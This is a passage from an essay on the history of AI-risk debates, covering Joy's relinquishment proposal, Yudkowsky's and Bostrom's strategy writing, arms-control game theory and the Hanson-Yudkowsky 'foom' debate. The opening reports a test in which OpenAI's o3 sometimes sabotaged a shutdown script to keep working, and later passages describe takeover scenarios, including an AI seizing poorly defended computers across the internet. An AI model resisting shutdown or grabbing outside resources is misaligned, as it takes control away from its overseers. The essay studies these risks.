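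Shah is right about the mathematics, but his objection is of limited comfort because companies want AIs that finish long tasks in the real world, which is the kind of system the drives describe. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to continue its work, even when told to allow the shutdown. When two Google DeepMind researchers repeated a version of the test with clearer instructions about which order took priority, the models complied. The sabotage may therefore have come from confusion about priorities as well as from pursuit of the task.

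Omohundro concluded that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected a self-improving AI to resist later corrections, so he wanted designers to choose its values with great care before it could improve itself, and to include respect for people's rights among them. He also wanted a kind of universal constitution, with social mechanisms to protect those rights among beings of very different abilities. His plan combined the Institute's concern with goals and Hibbard's concern with institutions.

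For such a society to be stable, weak members need some protection from strong ones. The website of Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), describes a possible basis for this in computer science. If P does not equal NP, as most specialists believe but nobody has proved, some problems are much easier to pose than to solve. A weak entity could then set a problem that a much stronger one cannot solve, as people do when they encrypt a file. This might protect a person's secrets and money from a superintelligence, but not the computer that stores them or the land it stands on.

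## Relinquishment, regulation and arms control

Omohundro wanted laws that would protect weak beings from much stronger ones. Other writers asked whether laws could stop people from building such powerful beings, or at least make them wait until they knew how to do it safely.

### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

The best-known proposal to stop development came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. Joy had designed microprocessors and software for 25 years without feeling that he was working on an intelligent machine. But progress in molecular electronics convinced him that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough to build such a machine. His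 own struggles to make software reliable gave him little hope that people would get the design right.

Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A self-copying machine or organism could spread from a single laboratory, and a small group would need only the knowledge to make it, whereas a nuclear weapon explodes once and requires rare materials. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system to defend the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic choice, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

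Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. An international ban followed in 1972. Joy argued that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them ends up arming its enemies. This is a good argument for giving up a weapon unilaterally, and part of it applies to an AI that nobody can control. But the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, which had no commercial use and doubtful military value, whereas an AI just short of the dangerous level would be one of the most valuable products ever sold.

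The 1972 convention is also a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. Joy expected verification to be difficult, since AI research gives off nothing like radioactivity and the same work serves civilian and military purposes. He called for inspections on an unprecedented scale and new legal protection for company secrets, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt an ethical code and have the courage to expose violations.

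Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He argued that these technologies would emerge from countless small and useful advances, so only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them. He thought anything less would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He accepted narrower limits, such as a Foresight Institute guideline against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and took some comfort from society's success in containing computer viruses. That comparison is not very reassuring, because people learned to contain viruses by suffering many attacks, and Joy had already pointed out that the worst a virus can do is disable a machine or a network.

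Xerox's chief scientist, John Seely Brown, and his co-author Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting the technology forward without considering how society would respond. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until public opposition slowed it. The example counts equally against Joy's pessimism and Kurzweil's claim that development is inevitable.

### The policy chapter of Creating Friendly AI

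In the last chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could much more easily end world hunger. Like Vinge, he thought a ban would just give the lead to whoever ignored it. He suggested that anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing should first rid the world of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

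He also thought that people judge existential risks badly, meaning risks that could destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Someone who finds every such risk unacceptable may prefer a plan with an alleged 5% chance of avoiding all danger, even if it leads to a 90% risk of catastrophe the other 95% of the time. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 85.5%, so accepting a 20% risk from the start is far safer, though it feels like giving in.

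Another problem with regulation was that nobody could check compliance. An inspector can verify that a self-copying device encrypts its own blueprint, which is another Foresight guideline, but not that programmers have been honest with themselves about the reasons they give an AI. Yudkowsky compared such a rule to a law requiring well-organised code, under which programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked well organised. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it might do harm by imposing its ideas on the others.

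He also worried that a law would freeze the theory of Friendly AI too early, since he expected to improve his own version. Within three years, a law based on his 2001 theory would have been enforcing a design he no longer believed in.

### Does delay make things worse?

Yudkowsky's main argument against delay concerned computing power, and it has four steps:

1. Computing power keeps growing, whatever happens to AI research.
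2. More computing power lets less able researchers build an AI, because they can make up in brute force for what they don't understand.
3. Making an AI Friendly depends on understanding its design, so faster computers do not make it much easier.
4. When AI first becomes possible, only brilliant people can build it, and they have the best chance of making it Friendly. Later, people who could never make an AI Friendly will be able to build one. Eventually a lone hacker could do it, or it might happen by accident.

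He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers become fast enough for it.

The second step has held up well, since developers of large neural networks succeeded with enormous computing power and a limited understanding of the result. The third is too strong, because safety researchers also use computing power to run experiments, and larger models are better at working out what people mean. The fourth assumes that the cleverest team leads. Yudkowsky acknowledged that money might matter more, in which case safety would depend on how many projects accepted a workable theory. Money has mattered a great deal, and there is still no workable theory.

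The main objection is that a delay also gives people time to develop a theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky treated the intelligence needed to invent one as unaffected by computing power, but the intelligence needed could still fall over time, because once somebody has worked out a theory, others only have to apply it.

Suppose that building an AI takes a skill level of 200, making it Friendly takes 180, and better hardware lowers the skill needed to build one by 2 points a year. If the skill needed to make it Friendly stays at 180, then after ten years some people will be able to build an AI but not make it Friendly. Research that lowers the skill needed for Friendliness by 1 point a year would delay this to 20 years, and research that lowers it by 2 or more points a year would prevent it.

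So the effect of a delay depends on whether it slows AI research or hardware. A ban on AI research that left the chip factories running would be the worst kind, because hardware would improve while work on Friendliness suffered from the same disapproval as the rest of the field. Yudkowsky expected this kind of ban. Slowing chip development while theoretical work continued would have the opposite effect, but he thought that was impossible, and he did not want it anyway while he believed AI was in a race with nanotechnology.

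### Ten projects but not a hundred

Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of a serious project, so a careless rival would gain little by leaving it out. But if computing power became so abundant that projects could breed AIs by trial and selection instead of designing them, Friendliness would take most of the programmers' effort, and any project that skipped it would finish first. In that case, he thought, humanity might survive ten competing leading projects, "but not a hundred".

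He gave no calculation, but the number of projects matters. If each project independently has a 95% chance of taking the trouble, ten projects will all do so about 60% of the time, and a hundred about 0.6% of the time. Competition probably makes the real odds worse, because a project that suspects a rival of cutting corners has a reason to do the same.

Yudkowsky recommended selective support, which means picking the technology you want and helping it arrive sooner. Its advantage over a ban is that each person who works on or funds Friendly AI helps from the first day, while a ban achieves little until its supporters have political power. However, supporting the safe version can also speed up the rest of the field. In 2010, for example, the founders of the AI company DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference.

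### Bostrom on the order of technologies and the singleton

In a 2002 article on existential risks, Bostrom set out a more general version of this strategy, which he called differential technological development. He thought a fully effective ban on a profitable technology was close to impossible in a world of many independent powers. But he argued that people could still influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order, so they should slow dangerous ones and speed up protective ones. In biology, that meant funding vaccines, drugs and sensors while obstructing work on biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could help with nanotechnology's dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

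The advice is clearest when the danger and the protection are separate products, like a weapon and a vaccine, but in AI they are often the same product. Training language models on human ratings made them better behaved, but it also made them far more useful, which attracted investment and sped up the industry.

Bostrom's other proposal, the singleton, dealt with competition directly. In 2006 he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced. Good's single machine under the United Nations and Yudkowsky's Sysop would both qualify.

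A singleton could end arms races and enforce limits on dangerous technology. It could also stop a slower process that worried Bostrom, in which competition favours minds that care only about surviving and multiplying. But a bad singleton would harm everyone, and no outside power could correct it. Bostrom's definition does not specify how a singleton would form, and any country that expected a rival to form one would have a strong reason to prevent it by force.

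Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, thought the attempt to create godlike machines would cause a war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split late in the twenty-first century into Cosmists, who would want to build the machines, and Terrans, who would rather kill the Cosmists than take the risk. He expected billions of deaths, partly because the death tolls of major wars had risen since the early nineteenth century. This is weak evidence, since no war after 1945 has been as deadly as the Second World War. But his reasoning about timing is sensible, because opponents would have to attack before the machines were finished.

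### Local and majoritarian strategies

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky later sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task.

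He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, he argued, but they take decades, and they look easier than they are because history books concentrate on the movements that won. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

People cannot simply choose the most convenient strategy, however, because the right one depends on what AI can do. Yudkowsky described four cases:

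| What turns out to be true of AI | What people have to do |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majoritarian: see that most developers build Friendly AIs, perhaps with the help of laws |
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of hostile ones | Local and easy: build one Friendly AI and recognise it as Friendly |
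| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, or protect humanity if it is Friendly | Local but very difficult: get the first one right |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite Friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous: make sure nobody ever builds a hostile one |

He compared the last case to dealing cards from a deck, which sooner or later produces the ace of clubs. An AI that refuses to grow beyond a fixed level would not help unless it could stop others from growing.

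Yudkowsky thought a decisive first mover was the most likely case. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and then gets nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to disable the rival's research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and other programs now design new proteins, but no nanotechnology followed within days. This suggests that a decisive lead requires more than one scientific breakthrough, though it does not refute the example, which assumes an AI that is already superhuman in general.

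His plan was to prepare for the first mover and switch to persuading most developers if no sharp jump in intelligence came. The technical work would carry over, but the political work would not have begun. He said himself that a majoritarian movement takes decades, so anyone who might need one as a fallback should start building it long before they know whether they will.

The chapter applies the same categories to the timing of technologies. Speeding one up is usually a local strategy, slowing one down is majoritarian, and stopping one altogether tends to require unanimity. Yudkowsky proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every 18 months. He considered faster computers a net loss for safety but had no plan to slow their development.

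He argued that whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe is a fact of nature, like the speed of light. That may be true, but the number of people in a position to defect is not fixed by nature. If building a dangerous AI takes equipment that only a few factories can make, an agreement among a few governments might be enough. That agreement would still be very hard to reach, but much easier than getting the consent of every programmer on Earth.

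### When rivals would gain by cooperating

The Singularity Institute's researchers began to study such agreements soon afterwards. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) asked how far the history of nuclear weapons is a guide to AI. He then developed the analysis with the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. In an extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that countries would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to cooperate.

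They thought the danger to the balance of power would come from much faster research, not from robot weapons alone. A country that falls slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with nuclear missiles. But if AI speeds up progress 50 times, a country with a six-month lead can make 25 years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival starts, which might be enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. With a fivefold speed-up, the same lead would give only two and a half years' worth.

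Leads of this length are normal. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. Theft could close the gap faster with AI, because a thief can copy a finished program but not a uranium plant. The argument therefore holds only if the speed-up is large and security is good.

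A race would also encourage carelessness, because the winner would get most of the benefits while an accident could kill everyone. More computing power would let AIs work faster or in greater numbers, but people would then be unable to supervise them in detail. Shulman and Armstrong expected the lead to go to the countries that were most optimistic about the risks or cared least about them.

An agreement to slow down can leave both countries in a race better off. Suppose two equally advanced countries value coming first at 100, coming second at 20 and a disaster at 0. If they race and run a 30% risk of disaster, each can expect 0.7 × 60 = 42, where 60 is the average of 100 and 20. If they go slowly, share the benefits equally and cut the risk to 5%, each can expect 0.95 × 60 = 57.

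Now suppose one of them cheats in secret and is sure to win, with a 15% risk of disaster. It can expect 85, so the agreement will not hold on trust alone. There are three ways to make cheating unattractive:

- **Detection.** If a country that gets caught just finds itself back in the race, cheating stops paying when inspectors have more than about a 65% chance of catching it.
- **Fear of accidents.** If the cheater thinks its own project has more than a 43% chance of ending in disaster, it does better to keep the agreement even without inspectors.
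- **Trust in the winner.** If coming second is worth 90, because the winner would share, keeping the agreement is worth about 90 and cheating only 85.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a formal model of such a race in 2013. In their model, adding competitors made the race more dangerous, as Yudkowsky suggested in his remark about ten projects and a hundred. The danger could also rise when teams knew more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can catch up by taking risks.

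Detecting violations was the hardest part. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised plants, but Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every participating country. Punishment might also come too late, since a country that completed a secret intelligence explosion could ignore sanctions. The only solution they saw was for early AI systems to give some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those countries could then enforce safety rules on everyone else and take the later steps slowly. This arrangement would be close to a singleton, and the rest of the world would have to accept the winners' rules.

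In 2010 the Institute still preferred to build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered Joy by arguing that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. But they also said that international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race needed research.

Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about stopping. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI models, with no exceptions for governments, and said that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. He and Nate Soares of MIRI also argued for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers a long delay and published a plan for one in July 2026, which Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, summarises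 in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies and factories can produce. They would also track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts, use them under guard to work on safety, and build superintelligence in about 2040. The plan does not allow for a much longer wait, partly because treaties tend to collapse and a country that had hidden the other 1.5% of chips might set off its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.

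## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

For several weeks in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a small project could outgrow the rest of the world. The danger of hidden chips in Plan A depends on the answer. They replied to each other in long posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later republished the posts as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which Haggstrom (2013) describes as 730 pages long.

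Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Both men called this going "foom". Hanson thought improvements would spread through an economy of many AI systems, so no single system would pull far ahead.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that one AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%. Yudkowsky did not confirm that figure in his reply. He distrusted exact forecasts on this subject and preferred to say only which way things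 would probably go.

### How quickly improvements could build

A simple growth model helps to separate the issues. It is only an illustration, and neither debater used this formula. Let *I* be an AI's intelligence, starting at 1, with time in years, and suppose that it grows at this rate:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*k*

The exponent *k* measures how much a gain in intelligence speeds up the search for the next one.

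| Exponent *k* | Effect of a fourfold gain in intelligence | Intelligence after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Progress becomes 2 times as fast | 4 |
| 1 | Progress becomes 4 times as fast | About 7.4 |
| 2 | Progress becomes 16 times as fast | Already infinite, after one year |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the last row means that growth continues until it meets some limit the model leaves out, such as the supply of computers. Any exponent above 1 eventually leads to the same result, but the early stages can look ordinary. With an exponent of 1.1, the explosion takes ten years. After one year the AI has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for an exponent of exactly 1, a difference an observer could easily miss.

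The exponent also determines how the gap changes between the leader and a rival that starts 10% behind and cannot copy it. With an exponent of 2, the rival is at about 9 when the leader reaches 1,000. With an exponent of 1, it stays 10% behind, and with 0.5 it slowly catches up. But if the rival can copy every improvement, neither gets far ahead, whatever the exponent. So the dispute was partly about the size of *k* and partly about whether one project could prevent others from copying its improvements.

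### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own mind would create a feedback loop that had been missing throughout history. Evolution built human brains, and those brains produced science, farming and computers, but these did little to rebuild the brain. He compared the difference to spending or reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 over three years if the owner spends the interest, but the returns compound if the owner uses it to buy more bonds.

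A system that can improve itself may still stop improving. Suppose an optimising compiler makes any program 20% faster, including itself, and uses the time it saves to look for further savings. Its total gain rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%, because each gain is only a fifth of the one before. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average, but grows until something stops it if the average is 1.0006. For an AI, the lower figure would mean that one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all, while at the higher figure the series would never end. He thought Eurisko had stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones.

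Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off, and that growth at a pace people could follow would need an unlikely balance between the two. But the growth model also allows a middle course, since any exponent between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. His argument about timescales was better. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and nearly 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason for an AI's development to fall within that range just because human plans do. One reason it might is that while people still do part of the work, the AI cannot improve much faster than they can finish their share.

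Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees to argue that better brains do not become rapidly harder to build. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and by his figure the two species share 95% of their DNA, but only humans build computers. He reasoned that if each step up in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed on the way to humans, and he saw no sign that it had. He also doubted that human brains were near any natural limit. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, and he thought scientists lost so much effort to false leads and favourite theories that correcting these flaws alone would speed up their thinking a thousandfold.

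Hanson replied that someone can tell a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a fair answer to the list of flaws. The chimpanzee comparison is better evidence, but it mixes the effects of better brains and accumulated knowledge. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, while human abilities have grown enormously because people pass on what they learn. Some of the gap between the species must therefore come from accumulated knowledge, which Hanson considered the main source of progress.

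Yudkowsky also expected growth to come in jumps. A single insight can make a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did in physics, and he expected an especially large jump when an AI became able to do AI research itself. A sudden increase in hardware could cause another jump. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already planned, but then took over poorly defended computers across the internet or rented a large number of them. If this gave it ten thousand times as much computing power but made it only ten times as fast, the planned improvements would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on the larger system.

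### Whether one project could keep its gains

Most critics of this scenario objected to the speed. Hanson objected mainly to the idea that it would all happen in one place.

Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would have great difficulty sharing what they learned. Two AIs that see the same apple each form a concept of it, but neither can read the other's. In 2008 programmers usually trained a new system on raw data instead of importing what another program had learned. He expected an AI's improvements to its own code to be just as hard to transfer, so a project with a small lead would keep and extend it.

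Hanson thought the incompatibility Yudkowsky saw among AI systems came from researchers' habits rather than from the technology itself. He argued that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards. Academics wanted to publish papers and had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers would try much harder.

Yudkowsky added that AIs sharing improvements with each other would not help people much. Nobody can install those improvements in a human brain, so if a whole community of AIs took off together, humans would be like a country that could not adopt any new technology. On this view, humans could lose control even if Hanson was right about locality.

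One group might also take over without self-improving AI. Hanson thought scientists would probably copy human brains into computers before anyone wrote an AI by hand. He expected owners to make millions of copies of a well-trained worker and shut them down when their skills went out of date. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, objected that this economy required very effective control over the copies. He asked what would stop a government with a six-month lead from using the same methods to create a loyal workforce and dominate the world.

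Hanson answered that repossessing a worker's hardware and checking its record for signs of rebellion fell far short of what a world dictatorship would need. But he accepted that timing could make the outcome very unequal. If scientists learned to copy brains before computers were cheap, the copies would displace human workers gradually as computer prices fell. But if computers already cost far less than human wages when one group made the last scientific breakthrough, that group could gain enormous wealth. The second case is close to Yudkowsky's point about a sudden supply of hardware.

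### Hanson's economic history

Hanson had questioned the case for a fast transition since 1998, and by 2008 he had a historical alternative. He saw long periods of fairly steady growth with rare jumps to a much faster rate. His article *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) gives roughly these figures:

| Way of life | Began about | Time for the population or economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
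| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

Farming made economic growth nearly 300 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. If the next transition brought a speed-up in the same range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months instead of every 15 years. Hanson's estimate was slightly faster, with a doubling every week to month. He thought the transition would take a few years at most and, judging by past transitions, would be well overdue within a century.

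Hanson was therefore predicting very rapid change, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. But he expected the whole economy to grow at this rate. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, and he expected the same next time.

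Yudkowsky objected that every growth rate in the table depended on human brains, which had stayed much the same throughout. A trend may not continue when its cause changes. If researchers could think a million times faster, he wrote, technology ought to advance faster too, whatever the earlier trend. He was so sure of this that he would be "downright indignant" if it turned out to be false.

Hanson gave a chance of between 25% and 50% that the pattern would not continue roughly as before. This seems reasonable for a trend based on so few transitions, whose causes historians still dispute. But he then needed reasons beyond history for putting the chance of a sudden takeover below 1%. Even if the chance of the pattern breaking is only 25%, his estimate implies that fewer than one in 25 breaks would be a takeover.

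### Accumulated content and untested theories

Hanson distinguished a complex system's architecture, meaning its basic design, from its content, the many small, separate pieces of knowledge within it. He thought AIs would improve mostly by gaining content, which accumulates slowly and which developers can share. If so, the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but one project would have trouble getting far ahead of the rest.

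In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised themselves there, but nobody fully understood why the city worked so well. He did not expect someone to discover a grand theory of cities, build a vastly better one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work by getting many details right, and he thought minds did too.

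A single project could win through architecture only by making a long run of powerful discoveries. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, but he thought this was still far too little. Taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, which he counted as about sixty doublings. To do that in a week, an AI would have to double its capability roughly every three hours.

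Yudkowsky thought Hanson had misread his timetable. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to its critical point. The AI would then need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement, or about seven to twenty doublings, to reach nanotechnology, after which the rest would follow more easily. This timetable is much less extreme than Hanson's reading of it, but it relies on nanotechnology for most of the growth.

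The two also disagreed about Cyc, Lenat's database of common knowledge. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and Hanson admired Cyc for that reason. Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. A trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", he wrote, but the chimpanzee would not know that Paris is the capital of France. He thought real knowledge depended on the machinery behind the words. Hanson thought it was "pure fantasy" to expect to reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

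These disputes arose from a disagreement about evidence. Hanson thought people could easily invent a theory to fit the distant future, so they should rely on ideas that had already worked on familiar problems. He trusted the economics of growth because hundreds of researchers had tested it for decades, while Yudkowsky had developed his theory of intelligence largely by himself. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of humans using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

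Yudkowsky then applied Hanson's standard to Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers. In the model, machine labour became cheaper over time, but the model left out minds that think faster than humans. Hanson explained that economists usually combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky answered with the programmers' saying that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. This is a serious objection for research, where each discovery builds on the last. One scientist thinking a hundred times as fast might do a century of such work in a year, which a hundred scientists thinking at normal speed could not do.

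That advantage applies only to thinking, as More had pointed out in the 1998 discussion. Yudkowsky believed a well-designed mind would need much less data than a human does, but collecting it would still take time.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson looked for a historical test of the plan he had given his imaginary company UberTool, and the closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1962, three decades before Vinge recommended intelligence amplification, Engelbart proposed using computers to raise human intelligence. He wanted his team to build better tools and then use them to build still better ones.

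In 1968, Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. By Hanson's reasoning, if a small group could ever outgrow the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team should have had a chance, because it understood the power of computers years before almost anyone else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

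Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as insights. Those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users, and no single laboratory could make them all. He did not think Engelbart's team had missed a crucial insight, and he doubted that it would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled through time and seen a modern computer.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had failed to improve the part of the work that mattered. A word processor removes the struggle with the typewriter, but the writer still has to think of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the labour by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on outside companies for chips and electricity. In Yudkowsky's example, a group that creates only 1% of the progress it uses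 gains 0.5% overall when it improves its own work by 50%. He wrote that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

Hanson asked whether office workers with modern computers were really only 10% more productive than those of the 1950s, the sort of figure Yudkowsky had used. Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in the gains people could put back into making better tools, not in ordinary office productivity.

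With his 1% example, Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's main point that a small team gets most of its progress from the outside world. But he expected an AI to escape this dependence by taking over the work of the outside engineers. Engelbart's laboratory did not test this prediction, because it never automated that work. Its history does suggest measuring how much of an AI company's progress comes from the company itself, and how much of the company's own work still needs people.

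### What each view meant for planning

If one AI is likely to become more powerful than the rest of the world, the outcome depends on its values, and the best plan is to make sure that a very careful project builds it. Yudkowsky did not think testing would be enough, since an AI might change itself a billion times. He wanted new mathematics that could guarantee its goals would survive every change.

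Hanson separated two worries. A project might exploit its success at everyone else's expense, or its product might turn against its makers. For the first, he suggested that competing teams could buy shares in one another, exchange information and adopt common standards, so that no team lost everything when another won. For the second, he compared developers to the owners of pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay for any damage. Developers might need insurance, and their insurers would want them to test their AIs and slow down when necessary. He also suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to produce a believable estimate of the danger.

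Insurance works well when someone is left to claim for the damage. Nobody could collect after an AI had taken over the world, so an insurer would have little financial reason to guard against a takeover. Hanson acknowledged that wider regulation might be justified when an AI could be extremely destructive.

Hanson also worried that talk of a winner-take-all race could create one. If each side believes its rivals will use a new technology to dominate, it has to treat them as enemies and refuse to share. Yudkowsky thought the danger depended on the technology. When progress is somewhat steep, suspicion can lead to a takeover that sharing could have prevented. But if a single further discovery can give one team overwhelming power, teams that have shared everything up to that point will still be tempted to take over. He thought progress in nanotechnology would probably be somewhat steep, but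 that in AI a single discovery could be decisive.

Choosing between sharing and secrecy is harder than the choice in *Creating Friendly AI*, where designing for a hard takeoff was also supposed to help in a soft one. If Yudkowsky was right about a hard takeoff, sharing would bring every team close to causing one, including the careless teams. Secrecy encourages the race Hanson feared, and has no offsetting benefit if takeoff is soft. A planner cannot follow both pieces of advice and so has to judge which kind of takeoff is more likely.

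Hanson warned that most people would see a plan to build an all-powerful AI as an act of war, however kind its makers said its values would be. Yudkowsky replied that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was meant to avoid imposing the programmers' own values on everyone. Hanson also noted that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult, but hardly unheard of.

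Their sharpest disagreement about law was over whether it would still protect people once AIs had become far more capable. Hanson expected AIs to respect human property because they would need the same institutions to keep peace among themselves and would not want to weaken them. Yudkowsky thought AIs that could inspect one another's code would find it easy to agree on a legal system that left humans out. History gives his worry some support, since colonial governments often protected property among settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. For Hanson's plan to work, there must be some reason AIs could not make a similar distinction between themselves and humans.

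### The evidence since 2008

No small secret team has come close to overtaking the large companies that lead AI development, and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. Hanson expected this of an industry where information leaks out and progress takes enormous resources.

Sharing has also turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky predicted. Developers routinely download a trained model and adapt it, or train a new model on the answers of an older one. Yudkowsky had said that programmers rarely imported what another AI had learned, and he expected this to remain difficult. Hanson was badly wrong about how machines would acquire knowledge. Researchers built the successful systems by feeding huge quantities of text into fairly simple general designs, much as in the idea he had called a fantasy, rather than from hand-built collections of facts such as Cyc. He was right that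 content matters, since the text was itself a store of accumulated human knowledge.

Yudkowsky was right that an AI capable of humanlike work in one demanding field would probably be able to learn many others. He had argued that AI would not develop as separate specialists, each with good sense only in its own area. Each leading model of 2026 can write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions.

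In December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability even if it could not usefully rewrite itself, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against his view. The language models of the 2020s followed roughly this path. He ruled out a smooth climb past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. Models now outperform experts at parts of mathematics and programming but not at everything, so this stronger claim has only begun to be tested.

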